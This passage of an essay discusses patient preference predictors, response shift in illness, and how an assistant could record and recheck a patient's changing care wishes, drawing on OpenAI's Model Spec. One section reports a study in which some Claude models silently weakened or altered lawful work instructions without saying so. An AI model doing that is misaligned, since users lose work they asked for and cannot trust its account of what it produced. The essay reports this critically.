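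Supporters of the personalized version also cite a study in which language models used interviews with 1,052 people to predict their answers to a general survey. Earp and colleagues compare the study's "85% accuracy" with the record of human surrogates, but explain elsewhere in their paper that the models matched participants' answers about 85% as often as participants matched their own answers two weeks later. If people repeated 80% of their answers, the models would have been right about 68% of the time, no better than the surrogates, although the questions were very different. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, adds that the researchers gave the models the interview transcripts to read rather than fine-tuning them on each person's records, so the study is weak evidence for fine-tuning.

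Surrogates' own values and their assumptions about life with dementia also seem to affect what they recommend for patients who have it, according to Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026). A healthy son who imagines his mother's life as unbearable may make the same mistake as the healthy people who expected to be miserable on dialysis.

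### Old messages from an earlier self

*Patient preference predictors revisited* (2025) describes a race to build ever more complex predictors on the assumption that more data will make them more accurate. That assumption is doubtful if illness has changed a patient's values, because most of her records may come from before the change.

Suppose Marta left 2,000 messages from before her illness that bear on what she values, and 100 from afterwards. She puts her independence first in 80% of the earlier messages but only 20% of the later ones, which makes 77% overall. If her son finds another 2,000 old messages with the same pattern, the figure rises to 79%, so the extra data strengthens the outdated answer. Each later message would have to count as much as twenty earlier ones to bring the overall figure down to 50%. A language model's training material would have the same imbalance, although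 the model doesn't simply count messages.

Earp and colleagues imagine a model that predicts John would not want to be kept alive if he couldn't communicate with his family. The model cites a June 1990 email in which he said so after a friend's father had a stroke. They call the email relevant but not decisive. John may have written it in good health, decades before the decision, about a condition he had not experienced himself.

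Marchegiani argues that fine-tuning a model on a patient's statements strips away their dates and context, so an old joke can count as much as a recent, serious remark. She would instead use AI to search the patient's records and show relatives the relevant statements word for word, with dates and sources, sorted into those for and against the treatment. She argues that relatives should see any good evidence in the records directly, and that without such evidence the personalized model can only rely on patterns from other people while sounding like the patient.

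The first half of this dilemma is stronger than the second. Many weak clues might together support a prediction even if no single statement settles it. Developers could also keep dates in the training text, though they would still have to decide how much to discount old statements. But dated quotations would let Marta's daughter see that all the remarks about independence came before the illness. Finding the right quotations would require a good search, since assistants that retrieve passages by similarity often miss the offhand remark that shows a preference has changed.

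### What the defenders reply

Earp and colleagues answer that a personalized model could be more up to date than the alternatives. It could include messages from the patient's last weeks or months, while her directive may be many years old and her relatives may not have seen her recently. They reply to the objection that a model has only a fixed memory of the patient by pointing out that relatives also rely on memories of past conversations. This is partly right, but a daughter who visited every day knows what her mother stopped saying after falling ill, and fine-tuning may lose the order in which the patient said things.

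Prince and colleagues concede that a model might predict only what the patient wanted for her future health, and miss what the future person would want. Human predictions have the same limitation, they note, and they conclude that a prediction should be one part of the decision. They would pay particular attention to adaptation and future well-being when the model predicts that the patient would refuse life-sustaining treatment, because a mistake then may be fatal.

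The comparison with surrogates is fair but limited. The usual test scores both surrogates and models against what people say they would want in conditions they are only imagining, so it does not address the main worry. A model could match every answer Marta gave when she was healthy and still be wrong about what she wanted after years of illness.

Earp and colleagues suggest also studying people shortly before they lose capacity and, where possible, after they recover. The first group would provide the better test, because they have lived with their illness and can still say what they want. Survivors are harder to learn from. In *Should an AI copy of you help decide*, the doctor Emily Moin warns that some patients change their preferences after lifesaving treatment because they now know what it involves. Wilkinson and colleagues distinguish what a person would have chosen beforehand from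 what she is later glad that others chose. The treatment itself can make patients glad they received it, and those who died without it can't report regret.

### What response shift research adds

Research on response shift suggests some improvements, although nobody seems to have tested them in a preference predictor.

Statements made after the illness began should usually count for more than earlier ones. The start of the illness is a better dividing line than a statement's age alone, since two messages written a month apart may fall on opposite sides of a diagnosis. But the newest messages are not always the best evidence. A despairing one from the night before Marta's stroke may reflect only a passing state. Cheerful ones may reflect a lower standard or a recovered mood, and neither shows that she would accept a ventilator.

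A prediction should also become less certain as more time passes since the patient's last clear statement. Suppose a model estimates that mobility has 40% of the weight in Marta's priorities, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If her priorities drift at random, adding 4 to the variance each month, then after two years the variance is 25 + 24 × 4 = 121, and the standard deviation is 11 percentage points.

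| Time since her last clear statement | Likely range for the weight of mobility (95%) | Chance that it is above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% to 50% | 2% |
| Two years | 18% to 62% | 18% |

In the toy model, a weight above 50% would make her prefer the rehabilitation clinic to treatment at home. After two years, the best guess is still that she would prefer home, but the chance that this is wrong has risen from about one in forty to nearly one in five. A new diagnosis during that time should widen the range further.

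How long the range should keep widening depends on what the model is meant to predict. Earp and colleagues want to predict the values the patient held when she was last autonomous, so for them the range should stop widening when she loses capacity. Someone who follows Dresser or Jaworska would also want to know what a patient with dementia has come to enjoy or value since then. To learn that, they should watch and talk to her instead of extrapolating from her emails.

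Data from other patients could help when Marta's own records are not enough. It should come from people who have lung disease, because a survey of healthy people imagining the disease would build their mistaken forecasts into the prediction. Researchers could follow patients and record how their priorities changed from before the illness, or at least from its early stages. If people who once cared most about walking usually came to care more about their families, that would be a reason to adjust an estimate based on Marta's old messages.

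Wilkinson and colleagues describe a related proposal, the "digital life model", which would simulate how a person's outlook might change in different futures. It would draw on comparisons between how similar people expected to respond to such situations and how they did respond. The proposal is mainly for people who can still make decisions and want to think ahead. Register, Porsdam Mann and colleagues say in *Digital Life Models and Transformative Choices* that it remains to be seen whether such models are technically feasible.

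Even good data on typical changes would leave a lot of doubt about Marta. Patients with the same illness can change in opposite directions, and some don't change at all. Any later survey also misses those who refused treatment and died, so it may overstate how common acceptance was. If 70% of patients in such a study came to put family first, that would be a reason to look for signs of the same change in what Marta said and did after she fell ill, but she could still be one of the other 30%.

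## What should an assistant do when a patient's wishes seem to change?

After Marta's stroke, her doctors can no longer ask what she wants, so they have to guess. Before the stroke, her assistant can ask her and keep a record that would improve their guesses.

Suppose it is September again. Marta is in severe pain and says she wants treatment at home instead of at the rehabilitation clinic. The assistant can't tell whether she will feel the same by Friday, but it doesn't need to know that to help with what she wants now. This evening, it can tell the clinic she isn't coming this week, find out which nurses make home visits, and message her daughter if Marta wants company.

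Whether the wish will last matters when the assistant does something that has effects beyond the evening, such as saving the wish as a standing preference, relying on it in later conversations, or taking a step that is hard to undo. Marta can easily reverse a week's postponement, but if she gives up her place and the waiting list is four months long, she may not get another in time. The assistant can often grant a request in a way that leaves the other option open. If Marta knows about the waiting list and still tells the assistant to give up her place, that is her decision, and the assistant should pass it on.

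Fairly good evidence supports checking a patient's wishes again, since patients' choices vary with their symptoms, mood and beliefs about treatment. The evidence doesn't establish how an assistant should check, so the record, questions and drawbacks described below are proposals.

### What to write down

A note that says only "prefers home" leaves out most of what the assistant will need later. A fuller record might look like this:

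| | March | September |
|---|---|---|
| Wish | Rehabilitation at the clinic | Treatment at home |
| Said or inferred | Said | Said |
| Health and mood | Breathing steady, rested, hopeful | Severe pain for three days, little sleep |
| Reason she gave | "I want to walk to the shop again" | "I can't face the journey" |
| What she expected | The clinic would get her walking | Not discussed |
| Check again | After her next hospital review | When the pain is under control |
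| Status | Standing wish, in question since September | Present wish, not known to last |

The assistant keeps the March entry when it adds the September one. If Marta's pain eases and she asks for the clinic again, the assistant will have her earlier reasons on file. If she keeps asking for home, it can mark the March entry as superseded, with the date. It should then leave that entry out of ordinary answers, because an outdated note beside a current one can mislead a language model.

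The note includes a line for what the patient expected because a wish can change when the options do. In *Impossible choices*, Tao and Walsh describe JD, a 79-year-old woman in intensive care with lung fibrosis and cancer. She wanted to breathe comfortably, live seven more weeks to reach her 80th birthday, write two more chapters of her book, and die at home. Opioids eased her breathlessness but impaired her writing. High-flow oxygen kept her alive but confined her to intensive care. Comfort came to matter most to her, partly because living longer was becoming impossible. A note with only "comfort matters more than the book" would have left out that reason.

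The assistant should use events as well as the calendar to decide when to check again. According to Sawatzky and colleagues, chronically ill people whose health is stable are less likely to experience response shift. Asking Marta every month during a steady year would probably tire her and mostly pick up random variation in her answers. A new diagnosis or a hospital stay is a good reason to ask early. If the planned date passes without a conversation, the assistant should keep the entry but treat it as unconfirmed.

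### Three questions to ask again

The methods that researchers use to detect response shift suggest three questions. Their use by assistants should count as untested.

- *What matters most now?* "What matters most to you at the moment, and what would you give up for it?" This comes from the measures in which patients name and weight parts of their lives. Sawatzky and colleagues describe an analysis suggesting that people who had surgery for epilepsy came to worry less about seizures and care more about their social lives. A doctor who missed this might prescribe a drug that controls seizures but makes social life harder.
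- *What are you comparing with?* "You said this week was good. What were you comparing it with?" This helps to catch recalibration. In a trial that Sawatzky and colleagues describe, patients who had psychotherapy became more aware of their depressive symptoms, which could make their scores worse even as their depression improved. A clinician who relied on the score might stop a treatment that was working.
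- *How would you now judge your earlier view?* "In March you wanted the clinic so that you could walk to the shop. How does that seem to you now?" This borrows from the then-test, but it asks about a recorded wish, so Marta doesn't have to remember how she felt. She might say she was wrong about the clinic, that she was right at the time but things have changed, or that she still wants to go once the pain stops. Each answer calls for a different entry.

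The assistant should ask Marta the first question before it reads out anything from March. It should avoid asking "Are you sure?", which suggests that she shouldn't be. If she is tired, one question is enough.

Asking the third question at the wrong time could do harm. Sawatzky and colleagues point out that rehabilitation and many psychological treatments aim to change patients' standards and values. If Marta is working with a therapist on accepting that she can't walk far, an assistant that keeps quoting her old hopes could undo some of that work.

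### When is asking worth the trouble?

Suppose the assistant also keeps a short treatment summary that Marta's doctors read before they see her. It says that she wants rehabilitation at the clinic. After her request in September, the assistant can leave that line alone, replace it with "wants treatment at home", or talk to her first. The earlier calculation with Bayes' rule put the chance of a lasting change at 0.36.

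The harm scores here are invented. If the assistant wrongly keeps the old wish, the patient's doctors will offer her the clinic and she will have to turn it down, which scores 10. If it wrongly replaces the old wish, her doctors may stop offering the clinic without her ever finding out. This scores 40 because she can't accept an offer that nobody makes. Asking her takes time and effort, which scores 1.

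| Situation | Keep the old wish | Replace it | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary case | 0.36 × 10 = 3.6 | 0.64 × 40 = 25.6 | 1 |
| She is distressed, and a conversation would cost her 5 | 3.6 | 25.6 | 5 |
| Doctors may act tonight without speaking to her, so wrongly keeping the old wish costs 60 | 21.6 | 25.6 | 1 |
| The same night, but the assistant can't reach her | 21.6 | 25.6 | Not possible |

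The assistant should usually ask. If Marta is too distressed to talk, it should leave the old wish in place for now, note that it is in doubt, and ask another day. Urgency makes asking more valuable, because even a conversation with a burden of 15 for her would be better than either guess. If the assistant can't reach her, the two guesses are so close that slightly different burdens would change which is better. The summary should then show both wishes, with their dates and circumstances, and the assistant should alert the doctor on duty. Showing both is also sensible when the decision isn't urgent, while the question is open.

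The penalty of 1 is optimistic, because one conversation may not settle the matter. With penalties of 10 and 40, replacing the old wish is the better guess only if the chance of a lasting change is above 0.8. In the earlier calculation, a second request in the same pain raised the chance only to 0.40, so asking her then would tire her with no prospect of changing the summary. One request with the pain under control raised it to 0.73, which is still too low. Another on a second good day would raise it to about 0.93, if the two answers are independent.

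A more realistic plan is to ask Marta when her pain is under control, ask again on another good day if she still says home, and replace the old wish only if she says home both times. The expected harm of this plan is 3.0. The questions account for 1.4 of that, since the second is needed only 44% of the time, while mistaken replacements account for 0.9 and missed changes for 0.7. Leaving the summary alone is a little worse, at 3.6, but would be slightly better if each question did Marta 1.5 units of harm instead of 1.

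The harm from each kind of mistake also depends on the treatment. Suppose the summary said that Marta wanted a ventilator if she stopped breathing, but she had since decided against one. She would be unconscious when she needed it and couldn't refuse, so wrongly keeping the old wish might be as bad as wrongly replacing it.

### When to involve a clinician or a proxy

Marta's pain makes her answer harder to interpret, but above all it needs treatment. The assistant should encourage her to call her palliative care team that evening and should offer to make the call for her. Good pain relief would help her whatever she decides about the clinic, and would make her next answer easier to interpret.

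A clinician should also be involved if Marta suddenly becomes confused, wants to refuse or stop a treatment that keeps her alive, or makes a choice that depends on what she believes about her prognosis. If she talks about ending her life, the assistant should help her reach urgent care. It should normally get her permission before it contacts anyone, and could agree with her in advance on what to do in an emergency.

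Tao and Walsh give another reason to involve the care team early. They warn that clinicians can create an illusion of choice by offering options when only one is medically feasible. An assistant could easily do the same. If the clinic no longer accepts people whose lungs are as weak as Marta's, asking her to choose between the clinic and home would be cruel and pointless. The assistant should find out which options are possible before asking her to choose.

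A proxy is someone the patient has chosen to speak for her if she can't. While Marta can still decide, her proxy can't overrule her but can help if she agrees, for example by noticing that she doesn't sound like herself. If someone else has to decide, her clinicians should lead the conversation. Tao and Walsh cite a study in intensive care in which relatives who took an active part in end-of-life decisions were more likely to develop symptoms of post-traumatic stress than relatives who were told by doctors that the patient was dying. The study doesn't prove that making the decision caused the symptoms, but it is a reason to ask Marta's son what his mother has said she wants instead of what should happen to her.

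The assistant should not judge whether Marta has the capacity to decide. A clinician can examine her for delirium, check her oxygen and medications, make sure she can hear, and ask her to explain the choice in her own words. An assistant may have only a few typed messages, and if they are short and muddled, the cause could be confusion, a new painkiller or a cracked screen. If it wrongly concluded that she lacked capacity, she could lose the right to refuse treatment. It might also too readily find incapacity whenever a patient made a surprising choice.

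The assistant can report what it observed, such as "She lost track of the conversation twice tonight, which is new," so that a nurse can follow up. It is in no position to conclude that the patient lacks capacity.

### What developers' rules and clinicians' advice cover

Developers' published rules already cover some of this conduct. OpenAI's Model Spec is its public description of how its models should behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI announced a new version on October 29, 2026, and explained that models need judgement for situations their instructions don't address. The new version's section "consider context carefully" covers how memories and past conversations should inform a model's understanding of what people want, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

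*OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarizes the rules in that section. GPT should not treat a one-off request as a lasting preference unless the user says it is one. It should distinguish what the user said from what it inferred, and never let an inferred preference override an explicit instruction of equal or higher authority. It should weigh a memory's usefulness against the risk that the memory is out of date or GPT has misread it. If something is unclear or sensitive, or if a mistake would have serious consequences, GPT should state its assumption or ask. For example, an agent that pays bills automatically should check with the user when the bank details on a bill have changed.

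These rules suit Marta's case fairly well because they support meeting her request tonight without recording it as permanent. But checking whether a memory is out of date won't identify a recent wish that she expressed in severe pain. A record of her condition at the time would help.

One of the Spec's examples is close to Marta's situation. As 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026) describes it, a user who once asked GPT not to let them order sweets on impulse now wants to order a lava cake. GPT would violate the Spec by placing the order right away, which ignores the earlier request, or by flatly refusing, which gives that request too much weight. It should ask whether the user means to make an exception or would like to wait before deciding.

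Those two options leave out the possibility that a patient has changed her mind for good. Marta also never asked anyone to hold her to the clinic, whereas the cake buyer had asked to be stopped. An assistant therefore has less right to question Marta than to question the cake buyer.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance in hard cases. He also contrasts the Spec, which relies on principles and rules of action, with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasizes character and virtue. A rule such as "a one-off request is not a lasting preference" is easier to test, while an approach based on character leaves more to the model's judgement. That may help with a frightened patient whose situation no rule anticipated, but it makes the model harder for her to predict. A published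 rule is also weak evidence of what a model will do, since OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

Clinicians give similar advice. Tao and Walsh argue that one conversation can't settle a patient's goals, and that clinicians must revisit what matters most as the illness develops. They expect patients to swing between hope and worry, so JD could plan for her death and still hope to finish her book. An assistant that found both the plan and the hope in its notes shouldn't treat either as an error.

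But Tao and Walsh also want clinicians to recommend what fits the patient's values, even when that conflicts with her stated goals. They think presenting every decision as a matter of preference shifts responsibility onto patients and families. An assistant doesn't examine Marta and won't answer for the result, so the recommendation should come from someone responsible for her care. The assistant can prepare her for that conversation by bringing together what she has said about her family, her walking and her fears.

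### Objections to checking

Marta might reasonably resent software questioning her about her own wishes. The Model Spec warns, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that a model risks paternalism if it "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". GPT may help users reflect, but it must not treat its prediction of what they will decide as a decision they have already made.

Models sometimes substitute their own judgement. In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) gave 15 models 145 lawful work orders, such as writing a personnel policy, and counted how often they weakened or altered the instructions without saying so. Claude Opus 5.5 did this for 42.8% of the prompts and Claude Fable 5.2 for 29.7%, compared with an average of 5.8% for the other 13 models. In healthcare operations, the figures were 65.4% for the two Claude models together and 5.9% for the rest. The study tested business documents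 rather than conversations with patients, and its 145 prompts covered 12 areas, with only about a dozen prompts in each. But the same behaviour would be dangerous in a treatment summary, because Marta would have no reason to look for a change she hadn't been told about.

The assistant should first do what she wants today, then ask her openly about the summary rather than make silent corrections. It could also ask her permission on a good day: "If you change your mind while you're in pain, would you like me to ask you about it again later?" If she says no, the assistant should show both wishes in the summary and leave the questions to her doctors.

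Repeated questions can also burden someone who is already ill. Nurses, doctors and relatives may all be asking Marta how she is and what she wants. According to 日本時事新聞, the Spec instructs GPT to carry over earlier preferences and corrections so that users don't have to repeat themselves, and a sick person has more reason than most to want that. The cost calculation suggests that the assistant should ask only when her answer could change something. The assistant could also use what she has already told her nurse, if she agrees to share it, and it should let her postpone the subject for as long as she likes.

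Privacy is harder to protect, because a record that links Marta's wishes to her moods reveals more about her than a list of preferences. The Spec requires GPT to consider whether information from one setting belongs in another. In *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, Loupia (2026) describes a user who has told ChatGPT she is pregnant and asks it to write to her colleagues about changing restaurants. The message must not mention the pregnancy. Similarly, if Marta's son asks what to pack for the clinic, the assistant shouldn't tell him that his mother was in despair on Tuesday. It could say it can't confirm her plans and suggest he ask her.

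The assistant should also record only what it needs to interpret Marta's wish later. "In severe pain, slept badly" is enough, so it need not store the whole conversation. Marta should be able to read, correct and delete every entry. Deletion conflicts with keeping old entries, but her request to delete should prevail. According to Cornelißen, the Spec forbids GPT from claiming to have deleted something when it doesn't know that it has. That rule could matter a great deal to a patient who thinks her doctors can no longer see an old refusal of treatment.

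The last objection is that people tend to doubt only the changes they dislike. Marta's son might blame the pain when she asks to stay at home, but if she asks for the clinic while in the same pain, he might take it as proof that she is fighting. An assistant could pick up the same bias from its training, or from a hospital that wants to fill its beds. Suppose 100 patients ask to stay at home and another 100 ask for the clinic, all because of a passing state, and checking corrects 80% of such entries. An assistant that checks only the requests for home will leave 20 mistaken entries for home and 100 for the clinic, even though each question it asked was reasonable.

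The assistant may have good reason to check a change more carefully if it is harder to undo, as when Marta would lose her place. That difficulty has to be the reason, whichever way she is leaning. Developers could test for bias by running two versions of the same conversation, with the wishes swapped and both choices equally easy to reverse, and comparing how often the assistant asks her to think again.
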